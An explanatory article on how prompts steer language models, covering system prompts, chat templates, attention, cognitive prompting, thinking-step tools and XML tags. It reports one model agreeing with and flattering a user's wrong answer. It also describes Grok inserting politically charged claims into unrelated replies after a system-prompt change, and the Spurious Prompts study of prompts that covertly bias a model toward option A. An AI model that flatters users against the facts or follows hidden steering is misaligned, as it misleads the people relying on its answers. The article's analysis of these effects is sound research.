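# Cognitive-style prompting: steering a language model's attention with tasks and tags, and why fixed instructions leak into behaviour

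## How a prompt acts on a language model

A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it generates an answer, and it usually contains more than the user's question. The company behind a chatbot starts every conversation with a system prompt, which sets the chatbot's tone, duties and limits and stays in force until the conversation ends. Cognitive-style prompting directs a model by giving it thinking steps to carry out, such as clarifying the goal, filtering the material and checking the result. It may also use tags to mark what each part of the text is for. Part of the case for this approach is that fixed instructions, which are present at every turn whether or not the request calls for them, can change answers they have nothing to do with.

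In May 2025, a user on X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok gave the number and then, with no transition, added a paragraph about "white genocide" in South Africa (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). Questions about baseball and video games drew similar replies. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and also got a similar reply, according to Newsday. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company then began publishing Grok's prompts and promised that staff could no longer alter them without review, which suggests that the change was to the system prompt.

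The account is incomplete, though, because xAI did not disclose how the employee had changed the model, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's output attributed the replies to a system-prompt instruction to reflect a certain view of the subject "even if the query is unrelated". Models' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, and the exact wording matters here. If Grok's version is right, the model followed the instruction and the fault lay with whoever wrote it. If the instruction only covered what to say when the subject came up, the model applied it far too broadly.

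A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for system prompts that have no visible connection to a task but change how a model performs it. A second model wrote 24 candidates, with instructions to steer towards option A without saying so, and the search kept the best five and reworked them over three rounds. The resulting prompts used themes of primacy (one phrase suggested to the writing model was "the initial path is the only path"). Under such prompts, Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, picked A on 99.7% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 92.2% under a plain command to always pick the first answer. Gibberish prompts from the same kind of search reached only 56.7%, so the meaning of the words accounted for part of the effect. On the same test, however, OLMo-3-7B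 picked A slightly more often under the direct command. The experiment establishes that such prompts exist, but not how often an ordinary system prompt has a comparable effect by chance.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a model can process text, a program cuts the text into tokens: whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every vocabulary entry as the next one:

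$$P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Sampling software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, which Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write as

$$p(y_{1:N} \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

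where $y_{<n}$ stands for the answer tokens already written.

The prompt $x$ appears in every factor. If a sentence about South Africa was in Grok's system prompt, it was part of the input for each token of the reply about HBO. The formula has no term that separates the parts of $x$ relevant to the question from the rest. Whether an irrelevant sentence shifts the probabilities depends on what the model learned in training.

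The other term, $y_{<n}$, means that a model's own words become part of its input. Once Grok's reply contained an opening such as "Regarding", the most likely continuation was presumably a paragraph on some further subject. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) used this property to switch off reasoning in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. An empty reasoning trace was placed in the prompt, and the model continued from there to its answer.

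A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer, works in the same way. Each partial result the model writes becomes part of its input, and the tokens of the answer depend on it. Early users had to ask for this reasoning, but developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without being asked.

### The chat format

A language model receives a chat as one sequence of tokens. A template joins the messages and puts special tokens at their boundaries to mark the source of each one. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) defines system text as instructions, persona and constraints; user text as input from outside; assistant text as the model's earlier output; and tool text as what came back from a program the model called. Each marker is an entry in the model's vocabulary, like any other token. In the small model that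 *Supernova* (2025) describes, the markers for system, user and assistant text are entries 8, 9 and 10.

In OpenAI's code example for gpt-oss, one function call combines a system message, a developer message telling the model to talk like a pirate, and a user's pirate-style greeting into a single list of numbers. The format also has "channels", described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which are labels in the same sequence that separate the chain of thought from the answer meant for the user.

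Some chat templates add text that nobody in the conversation wrote. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reproduces Dream-7B's template, which inserts a system message telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. (Dream-7B fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right, but its chat template works the same way.) The Qwen3 base-model template in *DUET* (2026) wraps the user's text but adds no system message. A person who leaves the system prompt blank may therefore still be running the model with one, depending on the template.

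Role markers are intended only to mark structure, but they also affect how a model responds to the text they label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes them as structural delimiters with no meaning of their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), changing only the role label around a byte-identical passage changed how often models explicitly flagged an error in it. The label has this effect because models learn different expectations for each role during training.

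### Why a system prompt is text and not a setting

A language model gains its basic ability to predict tokens by training on a large body of general text. Developers then shape its behaviour through supervised training and reinforcement learning. In supervised training, they supply a conversation with a good reply, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of that reply more probable given everything before them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a procedure scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The scoring can be mechanical. *DUET*, for example, scores mathematics by comparing the last boxed answer with the correct one, and programming exercises by running the code against tests. Much of the training of reasoning models uses scores like these, which depend only on the end result, so it favours whatever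 chain of thought tends to come before correct results.

Models also learn to obey system prompts through training. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) state that the precedence of system messages is "not directly programmed". To build their own training data, they gathered 1,850 system prompts from real assistants. One casts the model as Carlos the Duck, a resident of Baltimore's harbour who may answer only in quacks and gestures, and who has a secret that one exact phrase unlocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules in each prompt and then wrote user messages, some compatible with the rules and some in conflict with them, such as an order to Carlos to speak English. Each training example ends with a reply that follows the rules. The rule about the secret phrase is irrelevant to most of what a user might say to Carlos, so a model trained on such examples has to learn when a rule should have no effect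 as well as how to follow it.

An operating system protects a file by running code that checks the user's rights before each deletion. No equivalent check makes a language model follow its system prompt, although Mu and colleagues note that people often compare system-message precedence with privilege in computing. In one of their test cases, the system prompt limits the assistant to sales emails, and the user asks for an email to Apple's chief executive requesting help in cancelling a subscription. GPT-4o declined and explained its remit, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote the email. Both models had the rule in their input, but their training had led them to respond to it differently.

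Code determines where the system text goes and which role label surrounds it. It also applies temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token, in the same way to every token, whatever the text is about. Other controls that look like settings are text in the prompt. The reasoning level of gpt-oss, for example, goes in the system message, next to the model's knowledge cutoff date, according to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*. Training has tied this text to longer or shorter reasoning. In the tests of *BiasTrace* (2026), the larger gpt-oss-120b wrote chains of thought averaging 24 tokens at the low level and 86 at the medium one.

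Nearly identical points kept appearing in Grok's replies, and Golbeck took this as a sign that someone had "hard-coded" them. A sentence in the system prompt could have the same effect without any such code, because it would be part of the input to every reply.

### How attention weights mix information

Inside the model, each token has activations, long lists of numbers that successive layers update. Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through attention, for which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design behind today's models, gives the formula

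$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model computes three vectors from each token's activations: a query, a key and a value. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect these vectors for all tokens, and $d$ is the length of a query or key. To process a token, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of that token and of each earlier one, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because long vectors would otherwise produce large scores and push nearly all the weight onto a single token. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives the attention weights, which sum to 1. The output is the average of the value vectors, using these weights.

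Suppose a model is processing "French", the last token of "Answer in French", with $d = 4$. Let its query be (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three tokens' keys be (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Values are also vectors, but one coordinate is enough to follow the arithmetic.

| Token | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
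| Answer | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.90 |
| French | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | 2.06 |

The attention formula uses exponentials, which are always above zero, so every token in the calculation gets some weight, including the tokens of an irrelevant instruction. Irrelevant text can therefore affect an answer, but the effect may be too small to notice, either because the text's weight is tiny (only a millionth, for example) or because its contributions cancel out later in the computation.

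In the table, "In" has the smallest attention weight but makes the largest contribution, because its value is large. Zeng and colleagues break a model's prediction down into contributions from single tokens, each of which depends on both the attention weight and the value vector. Rescaling value vectors let them change which of two conflicting instructions a model followed, whereas attention steering changes the attention weights.

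Writing about prompts often confuses attention weights with attention in the everyday sense, or focus, which is what a model's text or internal state is about. A prompt that tells a model to pay attention to the deadline is a request about focus. Its tokens will shift attention weights somewhere in the network, but nothing in the attention formula links the word "attention" to a higher weight on the word "deadline". Each attention head, one of many parallel copies of the calculation, also has its own set of weights, and Zeng and colleagues count up to 1,024 heads in a small Llama model. A model can write only about the deadline while many of those heads put most of their weight on other tokens. A claim that a prompt improves focus therefore needs evidence from the model's output or activations, and a picture of attention weights from a few heads is not enough.

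### Three kinds of leak, and disclosure

A fixed instruction can leak into behaviour in three ways. In semantic leakage, irrelevant prompt content influences the themes or word choices of the output. For example, a garden centre's chatbot might fill a customer's birthday poem with roots and blossom because its system prompt is full of plants. In over-application, the model follows a rule where it doesn't apply. The same chatbot, told to add a pet-safety warning to every plant recommendation, might attach the warning to an answer about opening hours. In training transfer, behaviour trained under one prompt appears in conversations without that prompt. If the developer trains the model to be relentlessly cheerful under the garden-centre prompt, it might later be cheerful without it.

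In its replies about South Africa, Grok over-applied its instruction if that instruction covered only what to say on the subject, but simply followed it if Grok's account of the wording was right. The prompts of Batorski and colleagues come closest to semantic leakage, because a theme of primacy in the prompt reappeared as a preference for option A.

A "leaked" system prompt usually means one that a company kept private and outsiders obtained, rather than one that affects answers where it is irrelevant. Whether a prompt is public or secret does not determine whether it leaks into behaviour. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, holds prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others. Some companies publish theirs. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited Anthropic and xAI with doing so and found no such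 transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Publication helps with diagnosis, because outsiders who cannot read the prompt can only guess whether it caused a strange answer. However, the published prompt may not be the one in use. When Grok produced antisemitic replies in July 2025, the explanation that followed blamed a line of the system prompt, but the developer Simon Willison found that the line appeared nowhere in the history of prompts xAI had published.

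## Giving the model a sequence of thinking steps

A list of thinking steps relies on a model's own words becoming part of its input. If the first step is to state the goal, that statement is in the input for the second step.

### Cognitive prompting

Kramer and Baumann (2024) proposed eight such steps in *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting*. They drew the steps from cognitive psychology and called them cognitive operations. They also reworded the operations for arithmetic, and Ebouky, Bartezzaghi and Rigotti (2025) reprint the resulting prompt in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools*.

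The table below applies that prompt to a word problem from *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023). Megan has 5 pieces of candy. Mary has three times as many and then gets 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. The question is how much candy Mary has.

| Operation | General meaning | Instruction for arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal clarification | Settle the desired outcome | Restate the problem | Find how much candy Mary ends up with |
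| Decomposition | Break the problem into parts | List the given information | Megan has 5; Mary has three times that, plus 10; Max has 1,000 more books than Mary |
| Filtering | Select the relevant information | Identify what to find | Mary's total |
| Reorganization | Rearrange the data to simplify them | Assign variables | g and m |
| Pattern recognition | Find links to known solutions | Define each variable | g is Megan's candy, m is Mary's total |
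| Abstraction | Extract general principles | Set up equations | m = 3g + 10, with g = 5 |
| Generalization | Apply the principles | Solve the equations | m = 25 |
| Integration | Combine the partial solutions | Verify the solution | 25 − 10 = 15, which is three times 5 |

Several of the arithmetic instructions have little to do with the operations they stand for. Filtering should mean picking out the relevant information, but the instruction only has the model identify what it needs to find. No step has the model discard the sentence about Max's books, and the decomposition step has the model copy it out. Reorganization and pattern recognition both deal with variables. The eight instructions closely resemble the method schools teach for word problems, so a good result supports that method as much as the psychology.

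Kramer and Baumann describe the choice of steps as an optimization problem. If $C$ is the set of operations and $f(S)$ is the model's performance when it follows the sequence $S$, the best sequence is

$$S^* = \arg\max_{S \subseteq C} f(S)$$

where $S$ may have to meet conditions, such as starting with goal clarification and ending with integration. In practice, they settled on a fixed order through preliminary experiments. That order is the first of their three variants. In the self-adaptive variant, the model picks the next operation from the list at each step and explains its choice. The hybrid variant adds short summaries of problems that the model has already solved correctly with cognitive prompting.

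They tested all three on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Cognitive prompting beat plain question answering on every model. The hybrid variant did best overall and reached 95% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When that model chose its own steps, it most often used goal clarification, decomposition and pattern recognition, in that order, and longer sequences were rarer, so much of the list may be unnecessary for problems this easy.

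### Named steps or any written reasoning

Plain question answering is a weak baseline, because a model that receives only the question may answer before it has worked anything out. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Kramer and Baumann used. When asked how much water was in a mixture of two fruit drinks, the model answered "16 liters" before any working, reached the correct figure of 15 partway through its working, and still ended on the wrong answer.

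When Pushkin and colleagues started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", its score on GSM8K rose from 67.3% to 81.4%. Kramer and Baumann did not include this condition, so their experiment cannot show whether their gain over plain question answering came from the eight operations or from prompting the model to write out its working.

The hybrid variant also includes solved examples, which affect scores on their own. With 16 of its own step-by-step solutions in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B reached 84.4%, three points more than with the bare sentence. Human-written examples sometimes lowered scores. Mathstral, a model specialized in mathematics, scored 83.8% with no examples and at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K training set. Pushkin and colleagues think such examples distract a model because it also has to imitate their style and format. The hybrid variant avoids this problem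 by using material the model generated itself. Its lead over the other variants may come more from the examples than from the operations.

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tests named steps more directly, keeping the questions, models and scoring the same and changing only the prompting technique. One technique, plan-and-solve, tells the model to gather information, devise a plan and then answer step by step, much like a short cognitive prompt. Across eight models run without built-in reasoning and ten multiple-choice datasets, it beat asking for only the answer letter by 4.61 percentage points. "Let me think step by step" gained 4.41 points, and a version that told the model to think as a reliability engineer gained 4.25, although the questions covered medicine, physics and mathematics. The differences between these techniques were not statistically significant. Preet and colleagues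 did not test the eight operations, but their results give little reason to expect that naming the steps helps much.

Kramer and Baumann also tested their prompts on arithmetic, one of the kinds of task where written reasoning helps most. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models did almost as well without a chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Kramer's follow-up, *Cognitive Prompts Using Guilford's Structure of Intellect Model* (2025), moves from arithmetic to economic policy, but it is a position paper with one worked example and no measurements.

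### Removing irrelevant text before the model answers

A filtering step inside a single prompt has a built-in limit. Even if the model writes that Max's books are irrelevant, the sentence about them stays in the input and still receives some attention weight. Weston and Sukhbaatar's method, System 2 Attention, takes the sentence out. The model first rewrites the input $x$ without the irrelevant parts, and then answers in a second call that contains only the rewritten input $x'$:

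$$x' \sim \mathrm{LLM}(P(x)), \qquad y \sim \mathrm{LLM}(x')$$

Here $P$ wraps the original text in an instruction to extract the useful part, and $\sim$ means that the model generates the text on the left from the input on the right. In the method's name, "System 2" is a psychology term for slow, deliberate thinking, and "attention" means focus. The method changes the text the model receives but not the attention formula.

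Given the original candy problem, Llama-2-70B-chat included the 1,000 books in its equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the problem first, it dropped the sentence about Max and got the correct answer, 25. When the distracting sentences were on the same topic as the problem, the method raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

The gain was larger when the unwanted material was a user's opinion. In one prompt, the user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. The model agreed and praised the user, but after rewriting the question it named Keanu Reeves. Across 200 prompts with such suggestions, some right and some wrong, rewriting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%. The same model scored 82.0% on the questions without any opinions, so rewriting recovered most of the lost accuracy.

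The first call's rewrite can also delete a detail that matters, which the second call can't recover. It removes a user's correct suggestions along with the wrong ones, and the plain model had done better with a correct suggestion than with none. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a variant that keeps the original text beside the rewrite, but this puts the irrelevant sentence back in the input. All of these results come from a single model from 2023.

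### Running each step as a separate call

Ebouky and colleagues extended the use of separate calls to other thinking steps. Their system prompt offers the model four "cognitive tools":

- "Understand question" breaks the problem down and points to theorems or techniques that might help.
- "Recall related" supplies two or three similar problems with full solutions.
- "Examine answer" looks for mistakes in the reasoning so far.
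- "Backtracking" finds the step that went wrong and suggests other approaches.

The model starts solving the problem and can request tools at any point, in any order, or not at all. When it requests one, the software stops generation, sends the tool's prompt and inputs to the same model in a fresh call, and adds the result to the original text. The model then continues from there. Using separate calls means each one contains only what its step needs. Tokens absent from a call receive no attention weight, so unrelated material elsewhere in the conversation cannot affect a checking step.

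The best-known result is for GPT-4.1, whose score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 44.6%. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so GPT-4.1 went from 8 correct answers to 13. A score of around 40% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

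The results for open models are more reliable because Ebouky and colleagues used larger test sets and averaged the results over more than eight runs. On the 500 problems of MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 57.0% to 74.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 71.7% to 73.7%.

They also compared their tools directly with cognitive prompting, on a set of 50 mathematics problems. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

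| Model | Question alone | Cognitive prompting | Cognitive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.6 | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.8 | 66.0 | 80.0 |

Ebouky and colleagues write that cognitive prompting reliably matches or beats the baseline, but it scored slightly lower on both small models. The shortfall is about one problem out of 50, so cognitive prompting seems to have made no difference there. Kramer and Baumann had reported the opposite pattern on GSM8K, where smaller models gained proportionally more.

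The cognitive tools did best on all four models, but they also had an advantage unrelated to thinking steps. Ebouky and colleagues also let the model write code, which neither the plain model nor cognitive prompting could do. Their main results don't control for this, because they include no run with code but without cognitive tools. In competition mathematics, a short program that counts cases or checks a sum can help a lot. It is unclear how much the models used code this way, because the system prompt also instructs them to use Python only for calling tools.

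The results for single tools make this gap more serious. On the same 50 problems, Llama-3.3-70B gained 22 to 27 points from each tool alone, even though recalling similar problems and checking a finished answer are very different tasks. The gains may be so similar because much of the benefit came from something the four set-ups shared, such as the system prompt, the option to write code or the extra calls. On the smaller Qwen model, each tool alone added less than five points.

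### Step orders taken from successful reasoning

Kramer and Baumann and Ebouky and colleagues chose their steps by hand. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) derived theirs from reasoning that had led to correct answers. A later revision of the paper lists 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, backtracking and selective attention. Selective attention is a psychology term for picking out the relevant details and is unrelated to attention weights. They used GPT-4.1 to mark where each element occurred in about 192,000 written chains of thought, or traces, from 18 models.

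They turned each trace into a graph whose links record whether one element follows another, contains it or runs alongside it. To find which links go with correct answers, they used normalized pointwise mutual information, which for a link $e$ and success $s$ is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(e,s) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(e,s)}{p(e)\,p(s)}}{-\log p(e,s)}$$

The value is 0 if the link and success occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. For each type of problem, the recommended order starts with the element most strongly associated with success among those that begin correct traces. Each next element is the unused one with the highest-value link from the element before it, until the order has seven elements.

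The recommended order for both algorithmic and diagnostic problems starts with selective attention. The most common order in the models' own traces starts with forward chaining, which means reasoning from the given facts towards an answer. Forward chaining came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnostic ones. The most common order on algorithmic problems ends with backtracking, which is negatively associated with success. That association doesn't show that backtracking hurts, since models presumably backtrack more on problems they find hard. Finding out whether a recommended order helps would take an experiment.

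Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned each order into a prompt, which the researchers placed before the problem. They call this test-time reasoning guidance. The prompts run from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas. The dilemma prompt first has the model isolate the values and constraints that conflict. The model then builds an account of the dilemma while it generates options and chooses a way to decide between them. Finally, it examines the decisive details and checks its conclusion for consistency. Each of the seven elements comes with a goal and five concrete actions.

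Li and colleagues tried the guidance on 15 open models, with 50 problems of each of 11 types. They split the models into three groups of five by their accuracy without guidance. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Group | All types | Well-structured problems | Ill-structured problems | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
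| Weakest | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

Well-structured problems, such as algebra, have clear goals and known methods. Ill-structured problems are case analyses, design tasks and dilemmas. The strongest group's gain on ill-structured problems came mostly from dilemmas and case analyses, and it gained only 2.0 points on design tasks. Even this group lost 4.0 points on logic puzzles.

The largest overall loss was 13.1 points, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that following a multi-phase plan is itself demanding, and that weak models cannot both follow the plan and solve the problem. Early chain-of-thought prompting had a similar limit. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) quotes the original finding that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Model strength does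 not fully explain the results, though, because the least accurate of the 15 models lost 22.7 points on well-structured problems but gained 21.3 on ill-structured ones.

The scoring method considerably weakens the result for dilemmas. GPT-4.1 graded every answer against a reference, which was the known solution if the problem had one. Dilemmas have no known solution, so the reference was an answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a response counted as correct if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good. "Accuracy" on dilemmas is therefore one model's rating of one answer against another. Claude also wrote the guidance, so the guided models may have matched the reference more closely because they set out dilemmas the way Claude does. Ratings by people who did not know which answers were guided would help settle this.

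This objection applies less to the well-structured problems, so the strongest group's 5.9-point gain on them is easier to trust. For both results, however, Li and colleagues compared guidance only with no guidance, so equally long advice with the steps in another order might have worked as well.

The choice of problems could also have made guidance appear to help strong models and hurt weak ones. For each model, Li and colleagues aimed to pick problems so that half of its original answers were right and half were wrong. On a second attempt, with or without guidance, a model that usually handles dilemmas well would probably correct many of its wrong answers, and a weak model would lose many of its right ones. Comparing guided answers with the original ones would therefore have shown this pattern even if the guidance were useless. Li and colleagues do not say how they avoided this. However,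 the strongest group's unguided accuracy was 59.0%, well above the roughly 50% that the original answers would give, which suggests that they ran the unguided models again on the same problems.

### What explicit steps add for reasoning models

Asking a reasoning model simply to think in steps adds almost nothing on questions with a checkable answer, because the model does this anyway. More specific structure may still help with long agent tasks and with problems that have no single right answer, but the evidence for that is weaker.

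Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. Telling the models to "Think step by step" rather than answer directly raised the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini by 2.9% and that of o4-mini by 3.1%, but lowered that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3%. The replies took 20–80% longer.

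Most of the models without built-in reasoning gained more on average, up to 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but some became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%. Meincke and colleagues infer that the extra reasoning can cause errors on easy questions a model would otherwise get right.

Preet and colleagues found even smaller effects in July 2026. They ran their prompting techniques on two gpt-oss models and two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and none beat a direct question by more than 0.51 percentage points. Switching reasoning on made a much larger difference, adding 12.74 points for GPT-5.4, though only 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. An eightfold increase in the reasoning budget then added no more than about two points. The comparison of techniques used only multiple-choice questions, and it covers only open models because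 the commercial reasoning models were given just the direct question.

Detailed rules might even lower accuracy. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested a prompt that forbids the model to use common sense or any number that is not in the problem. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 97% with these rules and 93% with a plain step-by-step prompt. On the full set of 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 94.00% with the rules and 96.36% without them, a difference of about 31 problems. Khan thinks the rules stopped the older model from making false assumptions but made the newer one read problems too literally. The evidence is weak because he ran each problem only once. He also identifies the newer model by a label dated October 2024, ten months earlier than the GPT-5 version in Preet and colleagues' tests.

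Practical advice has also moved away from step-by-step prompts for reasoning models. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter article, lists "Think step by step" among the techniques that have aged badly for these models. It recommends adjusting the model's reasoning effort instead and paying more attention to the rest of the context. The article quotes Anthropic as asking which "configuration of context" is most likely to produce the desired behaviour. Its case against step-by-step prompts rests on the figures from Meincke and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

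The gains that Li and colleagues report are the main exception among single prompts, since the models they guided were reasoning models too. Training on checkable answers may not have taught these models to monitor their work when answers can't be checked. Li and colleagues compared traces from models and people on 30 problems that needed no expertise. On a 0-to-2 scale, the models' verification score fell by 0.76 from story problems to case analyses, while the human score fell by only 0.16. A prompt that asks for checks on an open-ended problem may therefore add checks that the model would otherwise leave out. This would fit the larger gains on dilemmas, if those gains reflect more than the judge's preference.

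Agent tasks are another exception. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models on questions that require several steps and the use of tools. He compared ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, with two more structured set-ups that separate planning from execution. He preregistered the prediction that more capable models would depend less on the set-up. At the harder level, however, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model tested, gained more from the added structure than any other model. The structured set-ups made fewer tool calls there and recovered from errors more often. They use software to separate the stages, so they are more like cognitive tools than a list of steps in a prompt.

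## Tags, headings and capitals as signals in a prompt

Cognitive tools separate the stages of a task by running each in its own call. Within a single call, a prompt writer can only mark the stages with tags, headings or capitals. How a model responds to these marks depends on the text it was trained on.

### Role markers, trained tags and invented tags

Models learn in training what the role markers around each chat message mean, but these markers began as ordinary text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe how an early language model might follow the question "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?". Users got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, because a reply is the likely next line of such a dialogue. Developers later replaced the typed labels with markers that only the software inserts.

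Trained tags are those a model has learned to write itself. A reasoning model, for example, puts its chain of thought between an opening and a closing tag because its training examples did. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) taught two small models to use two new tags, "try" and "outcome". They took a million mathematics examples with written-out reasoning and split the reasoning wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggested a fresh attempt. They put each piece in a "try" tag, and a larger model summarized its conclusion in an "outcome" tag. A typical try was 689 tokens long and its outcome 103. They then trained the models further on the tagged examples and, for comparison, on the untagged originals.

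Across seven mathematics tests, the tagged version raised the average score of Llama-Nemotron-8B from 71.0% to 73.6%, and of a Qwen2.5-7B model from 63.6% to 68.7%. Most of the Qwen gain came from two small competition sets, where the model solved six more problems out of 30 and five more out of 40. It gained an average of 0.7 points on the other five tests.

The tagged examples were also longer, and the length alone might have helped. To check this, Sarwar and colleagues trained another copy of the Llama model with a repeated filler symbol in place of every outcome. It scored 72.2%, so nearly half of the gain remained without the summaries. Almost all of the other 1.4 points came from three competition problems, too few to show that the summaries helped.

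The tags also let a program find and delete each try once its outcome is complete. After extra training for this, deletion removed about 85% of the reasoning from the input, but the average score fell to 67.2%, below the score of the model trained without the tags. As with System 2 Attention, deleting text removes any help it could give the model along with any distraction. Sarwar and colleagues think some cuts fell in the middle of a step and some summaries missed the step's conclusion.

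Invented tags are ones the prompt writer makes up, such as `<contract>` around a contract. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Use XML tags* states that Claude has not been trained on any particular "best" tags and recommends names that fit the content. XML is a format for data files in which named tags mark the start and end of each piece of content. Models have presumably read many web pages and data files in this style, so they can treat `<contract>` as the start of a contract without training on that tag. But this reading doesn't give them a firm rule about what to do with the contents.

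### What an invented tag adds

Here is a short prompt without tags:

```
Summarize the letter in one sentence.
Dear Anna, the menu has to reach the printer by Friday.
Please translate it into Italian.
Keep it short.
```

And with them:

```
<instructions>
Summarize the letter in one sentence.
</instructions>
<letter>
Dear Anna, the menu has to reach the printer by Friday.
Please translate it into Italian.
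Keep it short.
</letter>
```

In the first version, "Keep it short" could be an instruction about the summary or the last line of the letter. The tags show that it is part of the letter. A blank line and a heading would probably mark the boundary just as well, and a prompt with only one part has no boundary to mark.

Developers recommend tags for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises using them when a prompt mixes instructions, background, examples and variable input. It also suggests putting long documents above the question, each in its own tag with a further tag for its source. Anthropic writes that tags reduce misinterpretation, but gives no figures. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* suggests combining Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, with XML tags to show where the parts of a prompt begin and end. OpenAI's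 newer model guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on tags, and its sample prompts are plain prose with a few lists.

The marks in a prompt can also affect the style of the answer. Anthropic notes that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the reply. It also suggests asking Claude to write its prose inside `<smoothly_flowing_prose_paragraphs>` tags, whose name also serves as an instruction.

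One experiment in *The Self-Correction Illusion* compares an invented tag with simpler marks and with a real role marker. The researchers planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B and told the model to audit its work. They then repeated the wrong step in different wrappers and counted how often the model explicitly rejected it, over 30 problems:

| How the wrong step reappeared | Explicitly rejected |
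|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| In an invented tag named "x" | 40.0% |
| In a system message, inside a tag named "memory" | 70.0% |

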